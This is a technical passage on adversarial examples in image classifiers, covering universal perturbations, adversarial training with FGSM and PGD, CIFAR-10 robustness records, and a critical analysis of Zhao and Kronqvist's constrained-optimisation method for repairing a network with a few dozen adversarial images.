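The explanation again involves directions shared across images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the smallest fooling perturbation for each of many images, and most of these perturbations lay close to a low-dimensional subspace. A random perturbation drawn from the subspace's 100 main directions fooled the classifier on nearly 38% of new images. An equally large random perturbation drawn from the whole image space, which has more than 150,000 dimensions, fooled it on 10%.

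Many of the patterns also work on other networks. The pattern made for VGG-19 changed the answers of five other networks on 54% to 74% of images. Goodfellow and colleagues had found on MNIST that when a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misread an adversarial image, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. They concluded that both had learned roughly the same weights from the same data. Ilyas and colleagues attribute this transfer to fragile features that the networks share. When they trained five network designs on the relabelled images, the designs that learned most from them were also the ones the original adversarial examples fooled most often. In toy models of superposition, the transfer rate rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' arrangements of features became more alike.

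The transfer of perturbations between networks is encouraging for repair because it suggests that many errors have a common cause, which a few examples might expose. But if a perturbation also fools a separately trained network, it may well still fool the original one after a small adjustment to its weights.

### How far a correction should spread

The linear classifier shows how correcting one image could help others. Its score on an image with label y = ±1, after the worst attack within the budget, is

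y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of all the weights. The second term is the 3.92 from the earlier example, and it is the same for every image. A repair that cuts the average weight size from 0.05 to 0.045 reduces it to 3.53. Every image then gains 0.39 under attack, provided that its clean score holds up.

A repair can also correct its chosen image without this benefit. Raising the bias by 0.39 corrects the same 7, but it lowers the margin of every 1 by 0.39. Both changes meet the requirement that one adversarial image be classified correctly. Which one a repair makes depends on the method and on whether the repair set includes images from the other classes.

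If the linear account were complete, a small repair set could protect many other images. Ten classes form only 45 pairs, and each pair would have a single worst direction, so Zhao and Kronqvist's 10 to 50 images would be about the right number. The curvature results suggest that the repair would spread only partially. Fifty perturbations can cover at most 50 independent directions, whereas the shared subspace that Fawzi and colleagues studied had 200 and still did not contain all of a typical attack.

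On the features account, a correction should help wherever the same fragile pattern appears, including in other classes that use it. But the pattern also helped the classifier with clean images, so a correction that helps widely should also reduce accuracy on clean images somewhat. Correcting a bug should help with hardly any other image. This difference makes the uncertainty about Zhao and Kronqvist's CIFAR-10 perturbation budget more important. If the budget is only about 1.6 brightness steps, it lies between two budgets at which likely bugs made up 64% and 40% of successful attacks in Crawford and colleagues' tests.

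Superposition suggests that a repair would carry over to some other images but not all. Separating two overlapping features helps with every image in which an attacker can exploit that overlap, but a few dozen images reveal only some of the overlaps, and separating features uses up the network's capacity. The account of Salvatore and colleagues is the least hopeful, because moving the decision boundary at fifty points may do little to shrink a region with thousands of dimensions.

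An experiment by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues comes close to testing these expectations. They made ten universal perturbations for one ImageNet network, added them at random to about half of its training images, and trained the network for five more passes. A new universal perturbation made against the adjusted network fooled 76.2% of images, down from 93.7%. When they repeated the process with ten more perturbations, the rate rose to 80.0%, and further rounds never improved on 76.2%. Training on the ten perturbations gave some protection against others, but the network remained easy to fool, even though it had learned from far more perturbed images than a small repair set provides.

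## Adversarial training on the whole training set

An ImageNet network fine-tuned on a small, fixed set of universal perturbations remained vulnerable to new ones. In adversarial training, the developer generates new perturbations at every training step. A decade of work on this method has raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from zero to about 75%, but it takes so much computation that a repair with 50 images looks very attractive.

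### One training step

Ordinary training looks for weights w that make the loss small on average over the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the average loss small after an attacker has done their worst to every image:

min over w of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(w; x + δ, y) ].

Here δ is the perturbation and E is the average over images and their labels. The attacker chooses δ to maximize the loss on each image, and the developer chooses the network's weights to minimize the average of these worst-case losses. If the worst-case cross-entropy loss on an image is below about 0.69, the network assigns the correct class more than half the probability under every allowed perturbation, so none of them makes it misclassify the image.

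Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with PGD. One step of their CIFAR-10 training goes like this:

1. Take a batch of training images, say 128, with their labels.
2. Move each image to a random point within the budget of 8/255, then take seven PGD steps of 2/255 to raise the loss. The weights stay fixed.
3. Compute the average loss on the attacked images, using the true labels.
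4. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights, move the weights a small step against it, and throw the attacked images away.

The attack takes seven gradient computations and the update takes one, so training costs roughly eight times as much as usual.

The last step treats the attacked images as fixed, although the worst perturbation changes with the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth and δ is the true worst case, since the gradient at that δ then gives a direction that reduces the worst-case loss. Neither condition quite holds here, because ReLU has a kink at zero and PGD finds only a local maximum. Mądry and colleagues argue that the update at least lowers the loss on the example PGD found, and in their experiments the adversarial loss fell steadily.

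Madry et al. also checked whether PGD was missing much worse perturbations by restarting it from 100,000 random points for each of five images per dataset. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, so one run of PGD is usually about as damaging as another. They conjectured that a network robust to PGD would resist any gradient-based attack. The conjecture has held up fairly well. Under AutoAttack, published years later, RobustBench lists their CIFAR-10 method at 44.04% accuracy, less than two points below their own result with 20-step PGD.

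### Why the attack has to be repeated

The linear classifier from the previous section shows how an adversarial example can stop working after further training even though the classifier remains just as vulnerable. With 784 weights of equal size, its worst perturbation lowered the score of a 7 by 3.92. Suppose the developer saves that perturbation, and further training flips the signs of half the weights without changing their sizes. Half of the saved pixel changes now raise the score and half lower it, so their total effect is zero. But a new attack that follows the new signs still lowers the score by 3.92, so the developer has to run a new attack to detect the vulnerability.

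Real networks show a milder version of this effect. Mądry and colleagues' robust CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 50.0% of the PGD images made against it, but 64.2% of those made against a copy trained the same way from different random starting weights.

A single image also has many different adversarial examples. The local maxima that PGD reached from random starting points had similar losses, but they lay about as far apart as random points within the perturbation limit, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees. Some perturbations pointed partly against the gradient at the original image. Mądry and colleagues took this as a sign that a small shared subspace does not capture all the attacks. A small repair set may therefore correct one adversarial version of a picture and leave many equally damaging versions untouched. Adversarial training deals with this by starting PGD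 from a new random point each time it uses the image.

### Training on one-step attacks

The earliest adversarial training used FGSM because computing one gradient per image takes little compute. Goodfellow and colleagues trained an MNIST network on an equal mixture of the ordinary loss and the loss on FGSM images. Its error rate on FGSM images at ε = 0.25 fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, and its accuracy on clean images improved slightly.

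These numbers come from the same attack that the network trained on. When Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network on FGSM images with a budget of 8/255, it scored 95.1% under FGSM, 90.3% on clean images and 0.0% under 7-step PGD. They attribute the higher score on FGSM images than on clean ones to "label leaking". FGSM uses the true label to compute its perturbation and produces such a narrow range of patterns that the network can learn to recognise them.

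Training can lower the FGSM loss by making the network robust to every perturbation within the budget, or by curving the loss near the image so that the gradient there points in a harmless direction. Curving the loss is often easier, but PGD can still find an adversarial example because it recomputes the gradient at each step.

The problem is worse for large perturbation budgets (ε). When ε is small enough, the loss is nearly linear, so FGSM and PGD find much the same images. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports this pattern for a CIFAR-10 network tested with AutoAttack. At 2/255, plain FGSM training gave 74.72% robust accuracy, close to the best one-step method tested. At 12/255, FGSM training gave 0.00%, with or without a random starting point. The plain version still had 80.23% clean accuracy, so a developer who checked only clean images and FGSM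 images could easily miss the collapse.

One-step training can work with extra precautions. Two later variants kept 30% to 32% robust accuracy at 12/255, and the better one reached 42.43% at 8/255, slightly below RobustBench's figure for Mądry and colleagues' method.

### Fine-tuning on the smallest perturbations

Another early approach was to train on perturbations only just large enough to change the answer. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, gave a fast way to find them. For a linear classifier with two classes and score f(x) = w·x + b, the shortest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary is

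r = −( f(x) / ‖w‖² ) · w,

which moves the image straight towards the boundary. For a deep network, DeepFool replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current image, moves to that approximation's nearest boundary, and repeats until the answer changes. It then lengthens the perturbation by 2% to make sure the image has crossed. This usually took fewer than three rounds.

They measured robustness as the average length of this perturbation divided by the length of the image. Robustness was 0.20 for a small convolutional network on MNIST and 0.023 for a stronger network on CIFAR-10. FGSM needed perturbations about five times as long to fool the networks on 90% of the images, so its average perturbation on the MNIST network was as long as the image.

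The researchers then fine-tuned each network for five more passes over only perturbed training images. DeepFool images raised robustness by about 50% on MNIST and about 40% for the stronger CIFAR-10 network. They also slightly reduced the error rate on clean images, from 1% to 0.8% for the small MNIST network and from 11.5% to 11.2% for the CIFAR-10 network. With FGSM images, the clean error rates of these two networks rose to 4.4% and 21.2%, and robustness sometimes fell.

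Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspected that the FGSM perturbations were too large. To test this, they doubled and tripled the DeepFool perturbations before fine-tuning. Robustness fell as the perturbations grew, because the network was learning from wrong labels. In one of their pictures, a "1" with a small perturbation is still a "1", but at three times the size it starts to look like a "7" while keeping the training label "1".

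This experiment is closer to a repair than to modern adversarial training, since the networks were already trained and all five passes used the same perturbed images. Some improvement is therefore possible without fresh attacks, but it was modest. A 40% gain on 0.023 gives about 0.032, which is still a tiny perturbation. The gain was also measured with the same attack used for fine-tuning, which can be misleading. In a separate test in the same paper, FGSM exaggerated the benefit of fine-tuning on FGSM images. The paper's result also raises a doubt about Zhao and Kronqvist's choice of the worst-misclassified images for repair, though the budget of 0.1 on MNIST is small enough to keep the digits readable.

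### PGD training on MNIST and CIFAR-10

On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues' network reached 98.8% clean accuracy after adversarial training with a perturbation budget of 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01. Under the strongest PGD attack they tried, with 100 steps and 20 random restarts per image, its accuracy was 89.3%. With ordinary training, the same network had 99.2% clean accuracy but only 6.4% under FGSM.

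On MNIST, the adversarially trained network learned to threshold its input. Only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer were active, and each had a single non-zero weight. These filters computed ReLU(αx − β), with constants α and β, which sets every pixel below a threshold to zero. Raising a black background pixel by 0.3 therefore has no effect if the result is still below the threshold. This works because MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and CIFAR-10 allows no equivalent shortcut. Thresholding alone was not enough for robustness. When networks had such filters built in by hand and were trained normally, PGD fooled them on every test image. The adversarially trained network's robustness also dropped sharply once the attacker's budget went slightly above the 0.3 used in training.

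On CIFAR-10, PGD training raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 3.5% to 45.8%, while clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 87.3%. A narrower network trained the same way reached 43.7% under the attack and 79.4% on clean images.

Network size matters more in adversarial training than in ordinary training. A boundary that keeps a whole box of altered images around each original on the correct side has to be more complicated than one that only separates the originals. The smallest MNIST networks learned to classify clean digits well, but under PGD training at ε = 0.3 they predicted the same digit for every image. Zhao and Kronqvist's networks are also small, so network size, rather than the number of images, may account for some of the limits on their repairs.

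### The CIFAR-10 record

Most of the improvement since 2017 has come from larger networks, longer training and artificial training images. The artificial images come mainly from diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic pictures. The first five rows below are from RobustBench, and the last is from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 conference paper by Wu, Song and colleagues. All robust accuracies are for AutoAttack at 8/255.

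| Model | Extra training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues' method | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| WideResNet-70-16, 2020 | None | 85.29% | 57.20% |
| WideResNet-70-16, 2023 | 50 million generated | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| WideResNet-94-16, 2024 | 300 million generated | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ViT-L/2, 2025 | Generated | 95.76% | 74.97% |

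The WideResNet-94-16 comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). It was still first on RobustBench in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also ranked it first that June. The ViT-L/2, a vision transformer, has a higher score but was not on the April leaderboard. Vision transformers cut an image into small patches and learn which patches to relate to each other.

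The 75.28% in Bunzel's survey is for a WideResNet-94-16 modified after training with an extra operation that interferes with the gradients AutoAttack relies on. An attack that computes gradients with a smoother approximation of that operation lowers the figure to 73.10%, slightly below that of the unmodified network. The ViT-L/2's 74.97% is therefore the better figure to quote as the record, although that model may not have been tested against attacks tailored to it.

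These results took a large network and a lot of computation for a dataset of thumbnails. Bartoldson and colleagues list 267 million weights and biases for a 70-layer network and 316 million for an 82-layer one, both as wide as the 94-layer network. Extrapolating from these figures gives the 94-layer network about 365 million, or about 2,000 times as many as Zhao and Kronqvist's largest network. Training it took 500 million images, counting repeats, and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that each training iteration with the 10-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

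Wu and colleagues trained the ViT-L/2 for 10,000 passes. If a pass means 50,000 images, as it usually does in this work, that is 500 million images. At the speed they report, this would take about 43 hours on a large part of a Google AI supercomputer.

Adversarial training with larger networks and more data is unlikely to make classifiers fully robust. Bartoldson and colleagues trained hundreds of networks of different sizes on different amounts of data and fitted a formula to the results. The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, and that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times what their best model needed.

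They then looked at the 2,629 test images that the model misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify these images, and 727 were "invalid", meaning that they no longer clearly showed their original class. In some, a horse had become a fairly convincing picture of something else. If people could classify all the images the model got right, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling. The close match may be partly luck, because three colleagues are a small sample and the team did not test people on the other 7,371 images. But the invalid images are good evidence that a perturbation of 8/255 is sometimes enough to change what a CIFAR-10 picture shows, especially when the attack targets a robust network.

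### The cost in clean accuracy

Robust networks make more mistakes on unmodified images than ordinary networks do. Bunzel compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench with ordinary ones. The robust models' clean accuracy averaged 12.0 percentage points below that of the best ordinary model and 7.6 points below that of an ordinary model of the same or a similar design. The ten most robust models averaged 5.85 points below the best ordinary model.

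The matched comparison is more informative but rough. Over half of the matches use a related design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. The models are also not matched on training data, so a robust model trained with 50 million extra images may be compared with an ordinary model trained without them. That would make the drop in accuracy look smaller than it is.

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy more as the perturbation budget grows. For the best one-step method in the 2025 study of catastrophic overfitting, clean accuracy was 89.02% after training at 2/255, 79.81% at 8/255 and 71.12% at 12/255. Training on DeepFool's minimal perturbations did not reduce clean accuracy.

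Researchers disagree about whether the loss of accuracy is unavoidable. The argument that it is unavoidable follows from Ilyas and colleagues' account of features. Suppose the shape of the ears identifies a cat correctly in 95% of pictures, and a faint texture does so in most of the remaining 5%. To score above 95%, a classifier has to follow the texture when it disagrees with the ears. An attacker can then create the same disagreement in any picture by reversing the texture. A classifier that resists this attack has to ignore the texture, so it gets the remaining 5% wrong.

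The opposing argument is that real photographs of different things are far apart. A photograph of a cat and one of a truck nearly always differ by much more than 16 brightness levels in some pixel, so boxes extending 8 levels around each don't overlap. A classifier that is right everywhere in the box around every photograph should therefore exist, and the loss would come from training methods that fail to find it. But those boxes also contain images nobody photographed. If the box around a horse photograph contains an image that people see as a deer, no classifier can label that image as people do and also count as robust on the horse.

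Much of the loss appears avoidable. Wu and colleagues trained a smaller vision transformer on different mixtures of real and generated images. With real images only, it had 77.16% clean accuracy and 56.85% accuracy under 40-step PGD. With 90% generated images, these rose to 94.40% and 73.77%. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) also reports gains in both, from using a diffusion model's internal representations as an extra training signal. Clean and robust accuracy are therefore not in strict competition at these levels, since they can rise together.

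Clean accuracy and robustness still compete to some extent. TRADES, a common training loss, adds the ordinary loss on the clean image to β times a measure of how much the network's output changes under attack. A larger β puts more weight on stability. When Wu and colleagues raised β from 2 to 6, clean accuracy fell from 95.21% to 93.07%, while robust accuracy stayed around 71%. Their ViT-L/2, trained with β = 3, beats RobustBench's ordinary network on clean images by a percentage point but remains almost four points below the best ordinary model.

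No robust CIFAR-10 model has yet matched the best ordinary one's accuracy on clean images, but the gap has shrunk enough that most of the original eight-point loss seems to come from a shortage of data and model capacity. A repair that adds neither will probably reduce clean accuracy somewhat.

### Counting the adversarial images

Attacking each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images once per pass produces 5 million adversarial images over 100 passes. That is 100,000 times as many as the 50 in Zhao and Kronqvist's largest repair set. Bartoldson and colleagues used 5 million images for the shortest runs in their scaling study. Training each of the two leading models took about 500 million, 10 million times as many as the repair set contains.

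The ratio of 100,000 exaggerates the saving. The 5 million images are variations on the same 50,000 photographs, and the network learns little new from many of them. Adversarial training also starts from random weights, whereas a repair starts with a network that already classifies well. The 50 images for the repair also have to be found. With seven PGD steps per image, 100 passes of adversarial training take 35 million gradient computations for the attacks alone. Running Zhao and Kronqvist's 3-step attack once on all 50,000 training images to pick out the worst would take 150,000, about 1/230 as many, not counting the computation for the repair itself.

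## Correcting a few dozen adversarial images by constrained optimisation

Zhao and Kronqvist start from a short, fixed list of adversarial images. They treat the repair as a constrained optimisation problem, looking for the smallest change to the network's weights subject to the constraint that it classifies every image on the list correctly. Adversarial training, by contrast, lowers the average loss on attacked images without requiring that each one be classified correctly.

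They are interested in short lists because one exact way of finding adversarial examples is slow. Kronqvist's (2024) lecture *Building upon MIP and "classical" optimization techniques* shows how to write a ReLU network as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here those variables are 0s and 1s that record whether each neuron is off or on. Solving the program either produces an adversarial example or proves that none exists. But each example needs its own program, and the simplest encoding works well only up to a few hundred neurons, so nobody could collect thousands of examples this way.

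Adversarial images were not scarce in the experiments because PGD, the attack used, finds many of them with little compute when a network is undefended. They would be scarcer for a network that is already fairly robust.

### The adversary-correction problem

Let ŵ be the weights of the trained network and w the weights after repair. Ideally, the repair would solve this problem:

minimise ‖w − ŵ‖²

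subject to C(x̃; w) = C(x; ŵ) for every x̃ within ε of x, and for every training image x that the network already classifies correctly.

Any solution would be fully robust on those training images. But every image has infinitely many perturbed versions, and each one adds a condition. Zhao and Kronqvist therefore keep only the conditions for the images in the repair set and add one for the clean training data. Writing T(w) for the average loss on the clean training images, the adversary-correction problem is

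minimise ‖w − ŵ‖²

subject to f_y(x̃; w) ≥ f_j(x̃; w) + δ for every repair image x̃ with true label y and every other class j,

and T(w) ≤ T(ŵ).

The first condition requires the correct class's logit to exceed each other class's logit by at least δ, for which Zhao and Kronqvist suggest a value such as 0.00001. The first version of their paper had no δ, so a tie between the correct class and a wrong one would have met the condition. With ten classes, the condition consists of nine inequalities per repair image, or 450 for 50 images.

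The optimisation minimises the sum of the squared weight changes to keep the search near a network that already works. Zhao and Kronqvist acknowledge that this sum has no direct connection with accuracy. They care much more about meeting the conditions than about finding the smallest change, and in the lecture Kronqvist is content with a solution that almost meets the conditions.

If training had already found the lowest possible loss, the loss condition would be too strict, allowing only weights with exactly the same loss. The paper therefore permits a small increase, T(w) ≤ T(ŵ) + ξ. Because T is an average, a repaired network can still satisfy the condition while misclassifying some clean images it used to classify correctly, if it becomes more confident about others.

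### A classifier with two weights

A classifier for two-pixel images illustrates the effect of the conditions. It computes the score w·x and outputs "A" if the score is positive and "B" if it is negative. Its weights are w = (1, −1), so its output depends only on whether the first pixel is brighter than the second.

The repair set contains one image, (0.4, 0.6), whose true class is A. Its score is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the classifier gets it wrong. Suppose the repair must raise the score to 0.1, an increase of 0.3. The smallest change to the weights that does this is a multiple of the image:

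w − ŵ = (0.3 / ‖x‖²) · x = (0.3 / 0.52) · (0.4, 0.6) ≈ (0.231, 0.346).

The new weights are about (1.231, −0.654). They come from the DeepFool formula with the roles of image and weights swapped, so the image stays fixed and the weights change.

The change also affects other images. The score of any image z increases by 0.577 times x·z, and because pixel values are never negative, no image's score can fall. An A at (0.45, 0.65) goes from −0.2 to 0.129, so the repair corrects an image that was not in the repair set. But the score of (0.3, 0.5) goes from −0.2 to 0.042. If that image is a B, the classifier used to get it right and now gets it wrong.

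The loss condition prevents this. Suppose (0.3, 0.5) is the only clean training image. Its loss rises whenever its score rises, so the score must stay at or below −0.2. The smallest change that meets both conditions gives w = (8.5, −5.5).

| Image | True class | Score with (1, −1) | Score with (1.231, −0.654) | Score with (8.5, −5.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.6), in the repair set | A | −0.2 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
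| (0.45, 0.65) | A | −0.2 | 0.129 | 0.250 |
| (0.3, 0.5) | B | −0.2 | 0.042 | −0.200 |

The classifier now labels all three images correctly, but the change to the weights is 21 times as long as before. The sum of the weights' absolute values, which determines how far an attack of a given size can shift the score, has risen from 2 in the original classifier to 14. An attacker used to need a change of 0.1 per pixel to push the B image to the boundary and now needs only 0.014. A repair can therefore satisfy every condition in the problem and still make the classifier less robust.

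This happened because two conditions leave no freedom in choosing two weights. The smallest network in the experiments has 40,908 weights and biases, so it can probably meet 450 conditions with a much smaller change. However, the optimisation problem does not measure how the network responds to a new attack, so the preference for small weight changes is the only protection, and it is indirect.

### Linear cuts and the quadratic program

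The two-weight problem is easy because the score is linear in the weights. In a deep network, the weights of successive layers multiply one another, so the set of weights that meets the conditions has a complicated shape. Zhao and Kronqvist replace each condition with a linear approximation, called a cut. Write m(w) for the correct class's score minus one rival's score on a repair image, and g for the gradient of m with respect to the weights, measured at the original ŵ. The cut is

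m(ŵ) + g·(w − ŵ) ≥ δ.

Backpropagation computes the gradient g. If the margin is −2 and the gradient predicts that a change in the weights will add 2.5, that change satisfies the cut. The true margin may differ from the predicted 0.5, because the gradient changes as the weights move.

The method also adds a cut for the training loss, (w − ŵ)·∇T(ŵ) ≤ 0, which rules out any change that would raise the loss according to its gradient at ŵ. If training has brought the loss close to a minimum, this gradient is nearly zero, so the first cut gives little information about how fast the loss will rise further from ŵ.

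Minimising a sum of squares subject to linear conditions is a convex quadratic program, which good software can solve reliably even with tens of thousands of variables. The experiments used Gurobi, a commercial solver. The result is a trial solution w¹, which is usually poor because the cuts are accurate only near ŵ.

The algorithm therefore makes a new set of cuts at w¹, using the true scores, loss and gradients there. It adds them to the old ones and solves the enlarged program to get w². The new loss cuts have the form

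T(wᵏ) − T(ŵ) + (w − wᵏ)·∇T(wᵏ) ≤ 0.

These are more informative than the first, because the loss is usually no longer flat at wᵏ. The algorithm repeats this for a fixed number of rounds, 20 in the main experiments. With 50 repair images, each round adds 450 classification cuts and one loss cut, so the twentieth program has 9,020 cuts. In one run with 50 images, the total amount by which wrong classes outscored right ones fell from about 250 to about 25 within three rounds.

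### Why convergence is not guaranteed

Zhao and Kronqvist adapted this approach from Kelley's 1960 cutting-plane method, which was designed for convex problems. In a convex problem, the points that meet the conditions form a set without dents or holes, and a cut removes only points outside it. Each round therefore brings the program closer to the true problem. The conditions on a neural network are not convex, so a cut can also remove good solutions.

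A network with one input pixel and one hidden neuron is enough to show this. Its score is u·v·x − 2, where u and v are the weights of its two layers and the bias is fixed at −2. When u, v and x are all 1, the score is −1, and the repair must raise it to 0.1.

At the starting point, the score rises by 1 for each unit of u or v, so the cut is u + v ≥ 3.1. The smallest change that satisfies it sets u = v = 1.55. The true score there is 1.55² − 2 ≈ 0.40, well above the required 0.1. The best answer is u = v ≈ 1.449, where the score is exactly 0.1, but these weights add up to only 2.898, so the cut excludes them. Because the algorithm never deletes a cut, it can't reach them in any later round. The new cut at 1.55 is weaker than the first, so every later program returns 1.55 again.

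Overshooting is fairly harmless here, but on a large network, cuts from different rounds could contradict one another and leave the program with no solution, or could keep steering the search away from weights that would work. Zhao and Kronqvist say they cannot guarantee convergence and know of no practical method that could for networks of this size. They stop after a fixed number of rounds and choose the best network found.

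### Choosing among 201 networks

Trial solutions often go too far, especially in early rounds. The algorithm therefore also considers shorter steps from the original weights towards each trial solution:

αwᵏ + (1 − α)ŵ, for α = 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1.

In the one-neuron example, the step with α = 0.9 gives u = v = 1.495 and a score of 0.235. This score still meets the requirement, with a smaller change. Twenty rounds of ten steps each, plus the original network, make a pool of 201 candidates.

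For each candidate, the algorithm computes the loss on the clean training images, T(w), and the total violation on the repair set, V(w). Each repair image adds to V(w) the amount by which its highest wrong-class score exceeds its correct-class score, or zero if it doesn't. V(w) leaves out the margin δ, so a candidate can have zero violation without having the required margin.

A candidate is Pareto optimal if no other candidate is at least as good on both measures and better on one. The algorithm filters the pool by this test. It then rescales both measures to run from 0 to 1 and picks the candidate with the smallest value of

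ω · (scaled loss) + (1 − ω) · (scaled violation).

The weight ω sets the balance, and a larger ω protects the clean images more. Zhao and Kronqvist found that ω had fairly little effect on the results and thought the filter mattered most, because it removes poor candidates.

That is a little surprising, since a weighted sum with ω between 0 and 1 can never select a candidate that the filter would have removed. The filter can change the result only through the rescaling. Suppose the pool holds these four networks:

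| Network | Training loss | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.05 | 250 |
| P | 0.06 | 5 |
| Q | 0.09 | 0 |
| R | 2.00 | 20 |

P beats R on both measures, so the filter removes R. With ω = 0.4, the formula then selects P. If the algorithm rescales the losses before removing R, R's huge loss shrinks the difference between 0.06 and 0.09 to almost nothing, and the formula selects Q. The paper does not specify whether the rescaling comes before or after the filter, and the pseudocode in the first version of Zhao and Kronqvist's paper has no separate filtering step.

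The algorithm's description requires ω > 0, but the experiments also use ω = 0. The algorithm then picks the network with the lowest violation regardless of its loss, so only the loss cuts protect performance on the clean images.

### Larger networks and stricter cuts

The quadratic program grows with the number of weights, so for larger networks Zhao and Kronqvist solve it in blocks. They hold some weights at their current values, optimise the rest, and then choose a new block. They prove that consecutive blocks must overlap. If the second block shares no weight with the first, its weights are all still at their original values and add nothing to the distance from ŵ, so changing them can't improve the solution.

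They needed the shortcut only for the CIFAR-10 network, where they fixed 80% of the weights in each layer at random and left all the biases free. One block was enough, because further blocks gave better solutions to the quadratic program but did not improve the repaired networks, so they never used the rule about overlap. They found no case where fixing weights made the program impossible to solve. About 35,000 weights remained free, and there were at most 9,020 cuts.

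The paper also describes a stricter cut, which asks the network to be right on a small neighbourhood of each repair image as well as on the image itself. The neighbourhood contains every image whose pixel changes add up to at most ε̄. The most damaging use of that allowance, to a linear approximation, is to spend it all on the most sensitive pixel. The cut therefore raises the required margin by

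ε̄ × (the largest entry, ignoring sign, of the gradient of the score difference with respect to the pixels).

With ε̄ = 0.05, the violation fell further, but accuracy under PGD was much the same, and Zhao and Kronqvist left the stricter cut out of their main experiments. The neighbourhood may have been too small to matter. It allows a total change of 0.05 across the image, while an attacker with the MNIST budget can change each of the 784 pixels by 0.1, for a total of up to 78.4. Measuring the neighbourhood in the ℓ∞ norm would have replaced the largest absolute gradient entry with the sum of all the absolute entries, which is the quantity a real attack exploits.

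### A finite repair set is enough in theory

Zhao and Kronqvist support the method with Theorem 1, which states that for some finite repair set, any optimal solution of the adversary-correction problem, if one exists, also meets the conditions of the ideal problem. The method therefore doesn't need infinitely many conditions or an attack run inside the training loop.

The proof assumes that each of the network's scores changes by at most K per unit of ℓ∞ change in the image. A repaired network gives each repair image a margin of at least δ. If the image moves by a distance r, the correct score falls by at most Kr and any other score rises by at most Kr, so the answer can't change while r is below δ/(2K). The network is therefore correct throughout a small ball around each repair image. Finitely many such balls can cover the whole ε-ball around a training image, and there are finitely many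 training images, so a finite repair set can cover the ε-balls around all of them.

The paper gives the safe radius as δ/K, which ignores that the rival class's score can rise as the correct class's score falls. The radius should be half as large, but this does not affect the argument. A slightly more serious error is that the repair set contains only adversarial examples, all of which the original network misclassifies. The covering must also include points that the original network classifies correctly, because a repair can cause the network to misclassify them, as happened with the image at (0.3, 0.5). The theorem therefore needs a repair set that contains ordinary perturbed images as well as adversarial ones.

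The proof doesn't use the loss condition or the requirement that the change be as small as possible. Any weights that classify the whole covering set correctly, with the margin δ, are robust. Such weights may not exist for a small network, since Mądry and colleagues' smallest MNIST networks failed under PGD training at ε = 0.3. The adversary-correction problem requires full robustness at only ε = 0.1, which is easier, but it also requires that the clean loss not increase.

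### How many images the covering needs

The ε-ball around an MNIST image is a cube in 784 dimensions. Take safe balls of half its radius, which is generous, since it assumes that the repaired network can already withstand half the attacker's budget around every repair image. Each dimension needs two of them side by side, so the covering needs

2⁷⁸⁴ ≈ 10²³⁶

repair images for a single training image. The same sum for a CIFAR-10 image gives 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵. Covering all 60,000 MNIST training images adds at most five digits to the first figure.

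These counts use the paper's definition of the ball, which does not include clipping. Clipping halves the range that must be covered for each black or white pixel, so for a digit with only black and white pixels, the count of 10²³⁶ would apply to balls with a quarter of the radius.

The radius in the proof is far smaller than either. The repair set must be chosen before the repaired weights are known, so K must hold for every set of weights the repair might produce. The paper suggests bounding each weight by a million. A path through four layers can then multiply a change in one pixel by 10²⁴. With δ = 0.00001, the safe radius is at most 5 × 10⁻³⁰, and covering one MNIST image takes more than 10²²⁰⁰⁰ balls.

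These numbers describe the proof, and little can be inferred from them about how many images a good repair needs. For a linear classifier, the image that the worst attack produces would be enough for each ball, except that the worst attack can change when the repair changes the weights. The theorem is therefore not evidence about whether 50 images are enough.

### Covering part of the ball

Zhao and Kronqvist accept that full coverage is unattainable, but argue that improving robustness takes far fewer images than perfecting it. They reason that if the network misclassifies most of the ball around an image, correcting even a small part of that ball helps.

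This argument depends on how they measure robustness. For a training image x, they define

R(x) is the fraction of the ε-ball's volume in which the network gives the same answer as at x.

R(x) is the chance that a random perturbation, drawn uniformly from the ball, leaves the network's answer unchanged. One network is "strictly more robust" than another if both classify the same training images correctly, R(x) is at least as high on all of them, and it is higher on at least one. The first version of Zhao and Kronqvist's paper defined the more robust network as the one with fewer training images on which some allowed perturbation can fool it. This is worst-case robustness, which robust accuracy estimates. The revised version introduced the volume definition and Theorem 1.

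The reply is reasonable for images with two pixels, where a ball of radius ε/2 covers a quarter of the ε-ball, so one correction can raise R(x) substantially. With 784 pixels, the same ball covers a share of about 10⁻²³⁶, and fifty of them still cover a negligible share. Covering 1% of one ε-ball would take about 10²³⁴ such balls. A single ball could cover 1% only if its radius were 99.4% of ε, in which case the network would already be almost fully robust around that point.

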